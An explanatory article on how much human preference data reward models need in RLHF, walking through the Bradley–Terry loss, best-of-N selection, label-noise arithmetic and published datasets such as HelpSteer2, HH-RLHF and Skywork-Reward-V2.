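# How much preference data a reward model needs, and what small curated datasets leave unspecified

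## What is preference data, and what does a reward model learn from it?

Preference data consists of judgements about which of two texts is better. Each item, called a preference pair or comparison, contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The label may come from a paid annotator, a user, votes on a web forum or another AI system. Developers of language models use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for responses that people would tend to prefer. They then use that number to select a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

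Reward models are trained on preference data because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or well-judged answer. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why comparisons work so well.

It is much less clear how many comparisons a developer needs. Published datasets range from about ten thousand pairs to tens of millions. Researchers have scaling laws that relate the amount of data to model performance for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. But *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found no such consensus on the right size for a preference dataset.

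### From a prompt to a training step

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, and their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, includes a few of the pairs their labellers judged. One prompt is a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. In summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all and whether the bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers judged A inaccurate, since she never says she doubts trying on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow. Labellers preferred A by four to three.

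The researchers picked this pair because it was hard, but disagreement was common in the rest of the data too. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Most pairs went to a single labeller. If the wedding post had been an ordinary training example, the dataset would contain a single vote for A or B, and the loss would not reflect how close the choice was.

Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model that has already gone through pretraining and often some instruction tuning. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score. The reward model therefore starts with what the base model has learned about language and the world, and it has to learn from the comparisons which of those things count in an answer's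 favour.

Something has to connect scores to votes. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a labeller prefers A to B a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points 95%. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

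loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 1.5 and summary B at 0.5, which implies a probability of 0.73 that the labeller prefers A. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen summary's score relative to the other's. The strength of this push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't occur, so it is almost three times as strong if the labeller chose B (0.73) as if they chose A (0.27). Stiennon and colleagues averaged the loss over 64 pairs for each update and went through the data once.

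With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Only other pairs limit the gap, especially similar ones where labellers made the opposite choice. If all seven votes on the wedding post were included in the data, the best-fitting gap would be log(4/3), about 0.29, which corresponds to a 57% chance that a labeller prefers A.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.31 as before. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the level by shifting all scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. The shift can even differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt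 to a Bradley–Terry reward fits the comparisons exactly as well, so a score of 3 on one question and 2 on another doesn't show which answer is better. They trained their own reward models on numerical ratings instead. A winning response may also be wrong. Lambert notes that when both responses are wrong, the label marks the less bad one.

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy can vary widely with how strongly annotators preferred one response. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of chat models, annotators also marked how much better their choice was. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs where the choice was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, compared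 with 50% for random guessing.

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but the size of the gap also matters for training a chatbot. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the HH-RLHF dataset, tested whether people preferred the higher-scoring response as often as the gap predicted, for example 73% of the time. The match was very good for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident. These results apply to responses like those in the training data, and the researchers found serious failures when they optimised a chatbot towards much higher scores.

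### Selecting and training with the score

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no further training, but each answer takes N times as much computation. It can work very well. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a model that answers questions using a web browser, and people preferred its best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against a reward model achieved 58% in the same comparison.

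Selection changes the distribution of answers, and researchers measure the change by the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by score and giving each its percentile u, between 0 and 1. The percentile of a single draw is uniformly distributed, while that of the highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence between these two distributions is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u for the highest draw, and that average is −1/N. With N = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. With N = 8,192 it gives 9.01 − 1.00, or about 8.0 nats. Drawing 512 times as many samples therefore increases the policy's KL divergence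 by only about six nats.

The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large N becomes, selection can at most produce the good output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that N draws will rarely contain the same one twice, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of one-word verdicts.

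Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The algorithm samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers nearly always subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where x is the prompt, y the response and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. At that price, a response that the trained policy produces 22,000 times as often as the original model (a factor of e^10) loses half a point of reward. They gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

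The exact solution to the objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.05, an extra 0.1 in score makes a response about seven times as likely relative to the others. Any constant that the reward model adds to all the scores for a given prompt cancels in the rescaling and doesn't affect best-of-N. Developers can therefore use scores with no fixed zero, but errors in the differences between scores can still affect both methods.

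In practice, reinforcement learning moves a policy further than best-of-n selection does. The summarisation policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained at β = 0.05 ended 14 to 19 nats from their starting points, compared with 5.2 nats for best-of-512. When the average reward was equal, labellers found summaries from the two methods about equally good.

Some tasks no longer need a learned reward, because a program can compare a mathematics answer with the known one or run tests on code. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, argue that such simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences, and Lambert's account of practice as of 2026 is consistent with this. Preference data remains the signal for qualities such as clarity, safety and helpfulness, for which nobody can write a precise loss function. Makers of image generators train on which picture a user selects.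 Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs by marking a correct solution as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert adds that many teams new to RLHF use AI labels or a ready-made reward model instead of human labels, and that people outside the companies don't know the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models.

### What the size of a dataset counts

Papers usually give the size of a preference dataset in pairs, but Ouyang and colleagues report training the InstructGPT reward model on 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 to 36 per prompt, so the dataset contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Most of them are redundant. Eight comparisons between neighbours determine a ranking of nine responses, and the other 28 pairs follow from those.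 When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples and did worse on new ones. They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

Conversations create a similar overlap. HH-RLHF contains about 162,000 comparisons, but a typical conversation supplied four of them, which suggests some 40,000 separate conversations.

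Preference datasets also differ in how many people label each item. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller. They still collected mostly single labels, because labelling every pair three times would have left them with a third as many pairs. HelpSteer2 used at least three annotators for every response.

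The number of annotators matters separately from the number of comparisons. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the HH-RLHF data, whereas HelpSteer2 drew on about 1,000 annotators. More comparisons from the same 20 people mainly provide more information about those 20 people's preferences. A reward model can still predict the preferences of people it wasn't trained on. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labellers and tested them on the others, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for the labellers used in training. But all of these labellers worked on the same project, and most had passed its screening test.

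The numbers of pairs, prompts and people in a dataset don't show where the responses came from. Lambert stresses on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the model in training or closely related models, because each model has its own writing style. For this reason, Meta collected new comparisons of responses from its latest chat models every week.

Even the number of pairs reported for a dataset can vary between papers. *Llama 2* lists OpenAI's summarisation data at 176,625 comparisons, nearly three times the figure in the original paper, and WebGPT at 13,333, fewer than Nakano and colleagues used for training. Different releases or filters would explain such gaps. The figures below come from each dataset's own paper, except the HH-RLHF total, which is the sum of the parts its paper lists. The table marks sizes from before 2025 as historical.

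| Dataset | Year | Size | Who supplied the labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation | 2020 (history) | 64,832 pairs | hired labellers | Stiennon and colleagues |
| WebGPT | 2021 (history) | about 16,000 pairs for training, of 21,500 collected | hired labellers | Nakano and colleagues |
| InstructGPT | 2022 (history) | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 ranked responses each | about 40 contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
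| HH-RLHF | 2022 (history) | about 162,000 pairs | crowdworkers | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Llama 2 | 2023 (history) | 1,418,091 pairs of Meta's own; 2,919,326 with public datasets | hired annotators, plus public data | *Llama 2* |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 (history) | 10,681 pairs | about 1,000 annotators | Wang and colleagues |
| WorldPM | 2025 | about 15 million pairs | voters on the StackExchange forums | Wang and colleagues |
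| SynPref-40M | 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million of them used for training | people and AI systems | Liu and colleagues |

As preference datasets grew to tens of millions of pairs, who labelled them changed. Meta's 1.4 million pairs are the largest set in the table that a developer bought from human annotators. WorldPM's pairs come from votes people cast on forum answers, and SynPref-40M pools public datasets that AI systems then sorted and relabelled under human guidance.

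## How far can a small, carefully labelled dataset go?

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 went against this trend. In June 2024, a reward model trained on its 10,681 pairs took first place on RewardBench, then a widely used public test of reward models. Wang and colleagues described in detail how they made the dataset, which makes it a useful case for studying what a small dataset needs to work.

### How Nvidia built HelpSteer2

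More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The team kept only what the users had written, sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, giving double weight to the most complex requests. Each prompt received two responses from different sources. Most responses came from three generations of Nvidia's models, and people wrote about 6%.

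Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, instead of picking a winner. If the first three annotators were more than two points apart on helpfulness, two more rated the response. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely.

The team measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises a gap of four points sixteen times as heavily as a gap of one. Early in the project, kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465. The team and its vendor clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the vendor removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, the team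 dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791.

Part of this rise is automatic, because removing ratings that disagree raises agreement whatever caused the disagreement. The 0.791 therefore describes agreement among the remaining ratings, not how well 1,000 people agree about helpfulness. The team and the vendor also discarded about half of all annotations. HelpSteer2 kept about 64,000 ratings, three for each of 21,362 responses, which implies that annotators produced roughly 128,000. That is not far below the 162,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF.

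### What it achieved in 2024

RewardBench has 2,985 test items, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average of a reward model's pairwise accuracy in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In the hard-chat items, the reward model has to tell a good answer from an excellent one. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older public datasets.

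| Training data | Contents | RewardBench score (2024) | Hard chat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs, at least three annotators per response | 88.8 | 80.3 |
| Open Assistant | more than 10,000 crowdsourced conversation trees | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | about 162,000 pairs | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| HelpSteer, the predecessor | about 10,000 prompts with four responses each, one annotator per response | 66.1 | 59.7 |

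HH-RLHF has fifteen times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, but the reward model trained on it scored 15 points lower. Llama 3 70B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the model, scored 76.0 without any reward-model training. On this test, then, asking this chat model which answer was better worked better than training a reward model on HH-RLHF or the first HelpSteer.

HelpSteer2 also has newer responses from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality. The closest match, the first HelpSteer, uses the same five ratings and has more responses, but only one person rated each response and a single older model wrote them all. It came last, so the rating format can't be the main reason for HelpSteer2's success.

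The first-place score, 92.0, came from training Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-4 340B on the same data. Other models have since beaten both results. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a 70B model called INF-ORM at 95.1. It also tests the older models on two newer benchmarks, where HelpSteer2's 70B model did badly. That model scored 52.5 on RM-Bench and 58.2 on RMB, compared with 79.1 and 73.0 for one of the paper's own 32B models. The 340B model did better, scoring 69.5 and 69.9.

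Wang and colleagues also used the 70B reward model to train chatbots. On each of four benchmarks, at least one of these chatbots matched or beat Llama 3 70B Instruct, for which Meta used 10 million training examples, but none did so on all four. Much of the performance came from an earlier stage of training on 100,000 example conversations, most of them generated by other language models. After that stage alone, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-step instructions, was 7.96 out of 10. The best chatbot trained with the reward model scored 8.28, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 8.16.

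### Ratings and preferences on the same prompts

HelpSteer2 attributes part of its dataset's success to ratings. A binary label doesn't record why a response won, so a reward model may learn that longer is better because longer answers win more often. A separate rating for verbosity makes it easier to distinguish length from quality. Ratings can also carry more information, up to 4.6 bits for two helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, compared with at most one bit for a binary label.

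Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put this to a fair test. Their annotators had rated both responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and then also chosen between them, marking the winner as slightly better, better or much better. The team removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and another 22% on which the average preference was close to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of label and reported these RewardBench scores in 2024:

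| Training signal | RewardBench score (2024) |
|---|---|
| None (the model acts as a judge) | 84.0 |
| Winner only, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Winner and strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with the weights extrapolated further | 94.1 |

The method that used preference strength best multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" pair counted as much as three "slightly better" ones. With it, preferences did about as well as ratings. The 0.3-point gap between them means little, because chance alone moves a score near 93 by about half a point on a test of this size, and the team picked the best of several saved versions of each model by its RewardBench score. The 1.5-point gap between ratings and labels that record only the winner is more credible, but it is small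 next to the differences between datasets in the earlier table.

Ratings and preferences aren't interchangeable. In nearly half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response. When the team converted the ratings into artificial preferences and used those for the second stage of training, the model scored 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. More detailed labels don't always help. The annotators also explained their choices in writing, but models trained to generate those explanations before a verdict scored at most 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a similar model trained to give only the verdict.

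The model that scored 94.1 led more than 140 others in October 2024. Using it to train a chatbot raised the chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions whose answers are judged by GPT-4, from 55.7 to 85.0. A different reinforcement learning algorithm with the same reward model reached only 58.6. Given a good reward model, the choice of algorithm mattered far more here than any of the labelling choices above.

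### Small datasets in 2025 and 2026

Later projects have also reached high scores with few human labels, usually by adding a large amount of something else. Chen and colleagues' RM-R1 models write out their reasoning before they choose between two responses. Their 32B model started from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, which scored 85.8 on RewardBench before this training. It scored 89.0 after training on about 9,000 examples, and 91.4 after training on the full dataset, with up to 98,000 pairs. But each of the 9,000 examples included, besides its label, a chain of reasoning written by a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

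*GFRIEND* (2025) starts from a very small dataset, samples chains of reasoning to find further preference relationships to train on, and reports results on par with large-scale training. Not all reward models that reason are trained on so little data, however. Those in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) learned from about 420,000 pairs.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained their reward model, POLAR, on 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three responses. They had first pre-trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 language models and training checkpoints. For each opening passage, one language model wrote two continuations and another wrote one, and POLAR learned to give a higher score to the pair from the same model. This stage requires no human labels, but for the 7B version it used 912 GPUs for 175 hours.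 The finished model scores a response by how close it is to a reference answer, so it also needs one for every prompt.

The researchers then trained a version without the extra pretraining. It was still competitive at predicting human preferences but less useful for training a chatbot. The chatbot's average score over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 60.8, compared with 63.2 when the reward model had the extra pretraining. The ranked examples and reference answers therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the gain. Pairwise accuracy alone would not have shown most of the benefit of the synthetic data.

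For programming, tests can replace annotators. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 24,000 problems with verified tests and collected solutions from a model while it was learning to solve them. They labelled solutions that passed every test as preferred and the rest as rejected. Their 8B reward model scored 84.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 81.4 for an 8B model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Each problem can supply many preference pairs, so the dataset can contain more than 24,000 pairs.

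Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team found that a small part of a large collection can be enough. They trained an 8B model on 1.8% of an early pool of 16 million pairs, and it beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. That 1.8% is still about 290,000 pairs, 27 times as many as in HelpSteer2, and the team needed the whole pool to select them.

### What the base model contributes

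If HelpSteer2 had recorded only which response in each pair was better, its labels would hold at most 10,681 bits, about 1,300 characters of plain text. That is too little to explain what makes writing good, medical advice sound and algebra correct. The labels can work only because the base model already distinguishes good answers from bad ones in many ways, and training has to select which of those distinctions should raise the score.

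Models' scores before reward-model training support this. Guessing gives 50% on RewardBench. Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct scored 85.8 before Chen and colleagues trained it and 91.4 afterwards, so it already had about 86% of its final margin over guessing. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the ratings model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the share is 79%. Additional labels then added little. When Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model to give verdicts without reasoning, it scored 88.8 with 9,000 examples and 90.9 with the full dataset.

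Reward models can also do well on subjects that their preference data barely covers. HelpSteer2 excluded prompts that contained code, yet the 70B reward model scored 90.7 on RewardBench's reasoning category, half of which is programming. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to value factual correctness helped the model on these tasks. Using a 340B base model instead of the 70B one, with the same labels, cut the overall RewardBench error rate from 11.2% to 8.0%.

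Results from small datasets are harder to interpret when the starting model is already instruction-tuned. Meta's 10 million training examples for Llama 3 Instruct included preference data, so a small dataset used on top of such a model adds to a large hidden one. This applies to *HelpSteer2-Preference* and perhaps to RM-R1, but not to the original 70B result of 88.8, which came from training the plain pretrained model. There is therefore a strong case that pretraining supplies most of a reward model's ability, at least for the abilities that RewardBench measures. The labels still matter, since the same pretrained model scored anywhere from 66.1 to 88.8 depending on which comparisons it was trained on.

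### The cost of random label errors

*HelpSteer2-Preference* found that adding data with less consistent labels made its reward model worse. Putting back the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement lowered the model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Also using all the annotations, instead of only the three most similar ones, lowered it to 92.3.

A simple calculation shows how expensive errors can be. Suppose that people prefer response A with probability p, and that a fraction e of the labels then flips at random. The data will show A winning with probability

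p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which means p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, the gap between each expected win rate and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The random error in an observed win rate falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to see the weaker preference just as clearly.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved a bound of the same form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The error of their method is at most of order 1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters it fits and n is the number of pairs. Their modified loss is correct on average despite the flips if the developer knows e, but more pairs are still needed to make up for the information lost. The proof assumes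 that every label is equally likely to flip.

If the error rate e is 0.30, a developer needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many pairs as with perfect labels. Asking three people and taking the majority lowers the error rate to 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, because the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. The developer then needs 3.1 times as many pairs, but each pair takes three labels, so the total is 9.3 times as many labels as with perfect labelling, compared with 6.25 times for single labelling. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates, with perfect labels as 1.

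| Error rate of one label | Pairs needed, one label each | Error rate of a majority of three | Pairs needed, three labels each | Total labels with three each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.028 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.104 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.30 | 6.25 | 0.216 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 0.352 | 11.4 | 34.2 |

### When repeated labelling pays

If labels are the only cost, majority voting with three labels per pair is always more expensive in this model, because it needs 1.33 to 3 times as many labels in total, depending on the error rate e. But new prompts and responses also cost money. At an error rate of 0.30, triple labelling becomes cheaper once a new pair costs about as much as one label. At 0.10, a new pair would have to cost about as much as four labels. Repeated labelling therefore suits work in which prompts are scarce or responses are expensive, for example when specialists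 write them.

OpenAI's preference for single labels in its summarisation project fits this arithmetic. If two labellers make independent random errors at the same rate and agree 72% of the time, each errs about 17% of the time. The majority vote of three such labellers should then agree 78% of the time with a researcher who has the same error rate, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed. At that error rate, labelling each pair three times is worthwhile only if producing a new pair costs more than two labels, and a language model can write two more summaries for almost nothing.

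HelpSteer2's annotators also judged mostly machine-written responses, so averaging out errors would hardly justify three ratings each on its own. But repeated labels also help identify which pairs to discard and which annotators are unreliable. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, and in practice they cluster. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and ranked the training pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two responses. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps. For the fifth with the smallest, it agreed less than half the time, and labels no better than chance teach a reward model nothing about which response is better.

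Lin and colleagues then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps. With Llama 2 7B, using the top 60% of pairs produced a chatbot whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses 90% of the time, compared with 80% when using all the pairs. Results got worse when they kept less than about half, probably because only the simplest preferences were left. This method needs no extra labels, whereas measuring a pair's true win rate to within ten percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels unless the pair is fairly one-sided.

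Test sets need clean labels more than training sets do. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model scores only 70%, however large the test set is.

### Errors that annotators share

All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose 70% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A single label is then wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Voting makes the error more consistent, and training on more pairs of the same kind strengthens the reward model's preference for the wrong answer. Filtering by agreement can increase the error further, since it may remove the minority labels that were right.

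AI annotators can share preferences in the same way. In late 2024, Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared its best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. The two models scored within 2.2 points on the hard-chat items that people had labelled, but Nvidia's was 11 to 19 points behind on the items that GPT-4 had labelled. Random errors couldn't have produced such a gap, so the Skywork model had most likely learned GPT-4's particular preferences.

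Automatic tests have the same weakness, because running an incomplete test again gives the same wrong verdict. Zhu and colleagues built one version of their reward model from problems with machine-generated tests and another from problems with verified tests. They then used each version to train the same language model, which solved 11.6% of a set of competition problems after training with the first and 16.0% after training with the second.

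Some of the preferences annotators share come from their instructions. Nvidia's guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise equal. The rule is reasonable, but one team chose it, and a thousand annotators who follow it will agree with one another whether or not users want shorter answers. To find out what users want, a developer has to ask people who haven't read the guidelines.

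## What do millions of comparisons add?

Forum users cast millions of votes on answers without reading any guidelines, and AI systems can label pairs in even larger numbers. In 2025, two teams tested how much such data helps a reward model. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI pooled the public preference datasets and spent about nine months checking them. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained WorldPM on 15 million pairs of forum answers and left the votes as they were.

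### How Skywork sorted 40 million pairs

The Skywork team first trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets, without further curation, and another on all 39 combined. They averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The combined data gave 68.9, slightly worse than the 69.4 from the best single dataset. In more than 99% of the pairs in the combined data, language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both.

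The team then built a procedure with two stages. The first started from 80,000 pairs in Skywork's own earlier dataset. Language models described each pair: the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators checked the labels under a written protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and get a language model to run any code, but they had to reach the verdict themselves. The team called these human-checked labels gold and the AI-checked ones silver. Eight rounds followed, each with three steps:

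1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. They searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the model found hard. A gold pair that the model got wrong brought in eight new pairs. One that it got right brought in 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A pair at p = 0.6 therefore brought in four, and a pair at p = 0.9 only one.
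3. Several language models labelled the new pairs and combined their verdicts. Their instructions included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human verdicts, as examples to follow.

This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions without any people. A pair stayed in if its existing label matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judged the pair, again with gold examples to guide them. The team also trained a separate reward model on gold pairs alone. As a further check, they kept pairs whose original label matched this model's preference and that of either the language models or the best first-stage model. About 26 million pairs remained.

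Fewer than 20 annotators made the human judgements, together producing 2,000 to 3,000 a week. Over nine months that comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000, less than half a percent of the final dataset. At the team's estimate of 10 to 70 cents each, they cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

### What the checking contributed

To separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, the team trained reward models at successive points in the process, using an early pool of 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage. For the last row, the team also reversed the labels that had failed its checks and added those pairs back.

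| Treatment of the labels | Starting data | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as found | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by the full procedure | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered by the full procedure, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, the team added 12 million pairs without curating their labels, and the resulting reward model was no better than the one trained on the starting data. Scores kept rising when the added pairs had curated labels.

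An 8B model trained on 290,000 pairs from the curated data beat INF-ORM, the best earlier open model. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that quality matters more than volume, but volume also helped once the labels were good. On the six benchmarks used for that comparison, INF-ORM averages 73.3 and the finished 8B model, trained on all 26 million pairs, averages 86.1. Filtering the first million or so pairs raised the score from 71 to 79, while the next 25 million added about seven points, so returns diminished. This split is rough because the early and final pools differ.

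Two smaller experiments, both confined to the first round, tested who should do the checking. In one, the team added unchecked pairs that language models had filtered on their own, and the score rose by 0.1 points. When people did the filtering, it rose by 2.3. The other experiment compared three ways of working for the same annotators:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain over the starting model |
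|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the AI-written description of the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each way of working used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain for unaided people is therefore too small to count as an improvement, and it is close to the 0.1 points for unaided AI. The large gain came from people who could look things up, run code and follow instructions specific to each pair.

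The result for AI alone may already be out of date. The early rounds used judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the team could not afford to run the newest reasoning models over the whole pool. When they later combined all the language models they had used, including newer ones, into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks. The finished 8B reward model roughly matched that judge, scoring 85.8, and cost much less to run. The version of the reward model that also used reversed labels scored 88.6.

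### Whether the chatbots improved

In an appendix, the Skywork team used several reward models to train two small language models with reinforcement learning. The chatbot scores below are averages over four tests of open-ended answers: MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena Hard.

| Reward model used | Its RewardBench score | Llama 3.1 8B chatbot | Qwen 2.5 7B chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained on example answers only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
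| Skywork's earlier 8B model | 93.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork's earlier 27B model | 94.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 93.4 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| None (the developer's own chat version) | – | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The earlier 8B model and the new 4B model score almost the same on RewardBench, but the Llama chatbot trained with the new one scored 6.6 points higher. The larger dataset therefore improved training in a way that the RewardBench scores barely show. This result still calls for some caution, because AI judges mark all four tests and language models labelled most of the preference data, so the judges and labellers may favour the same kinds of answers. The prompts for reinforcement learning also came from Skywork's pool, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on that pool.

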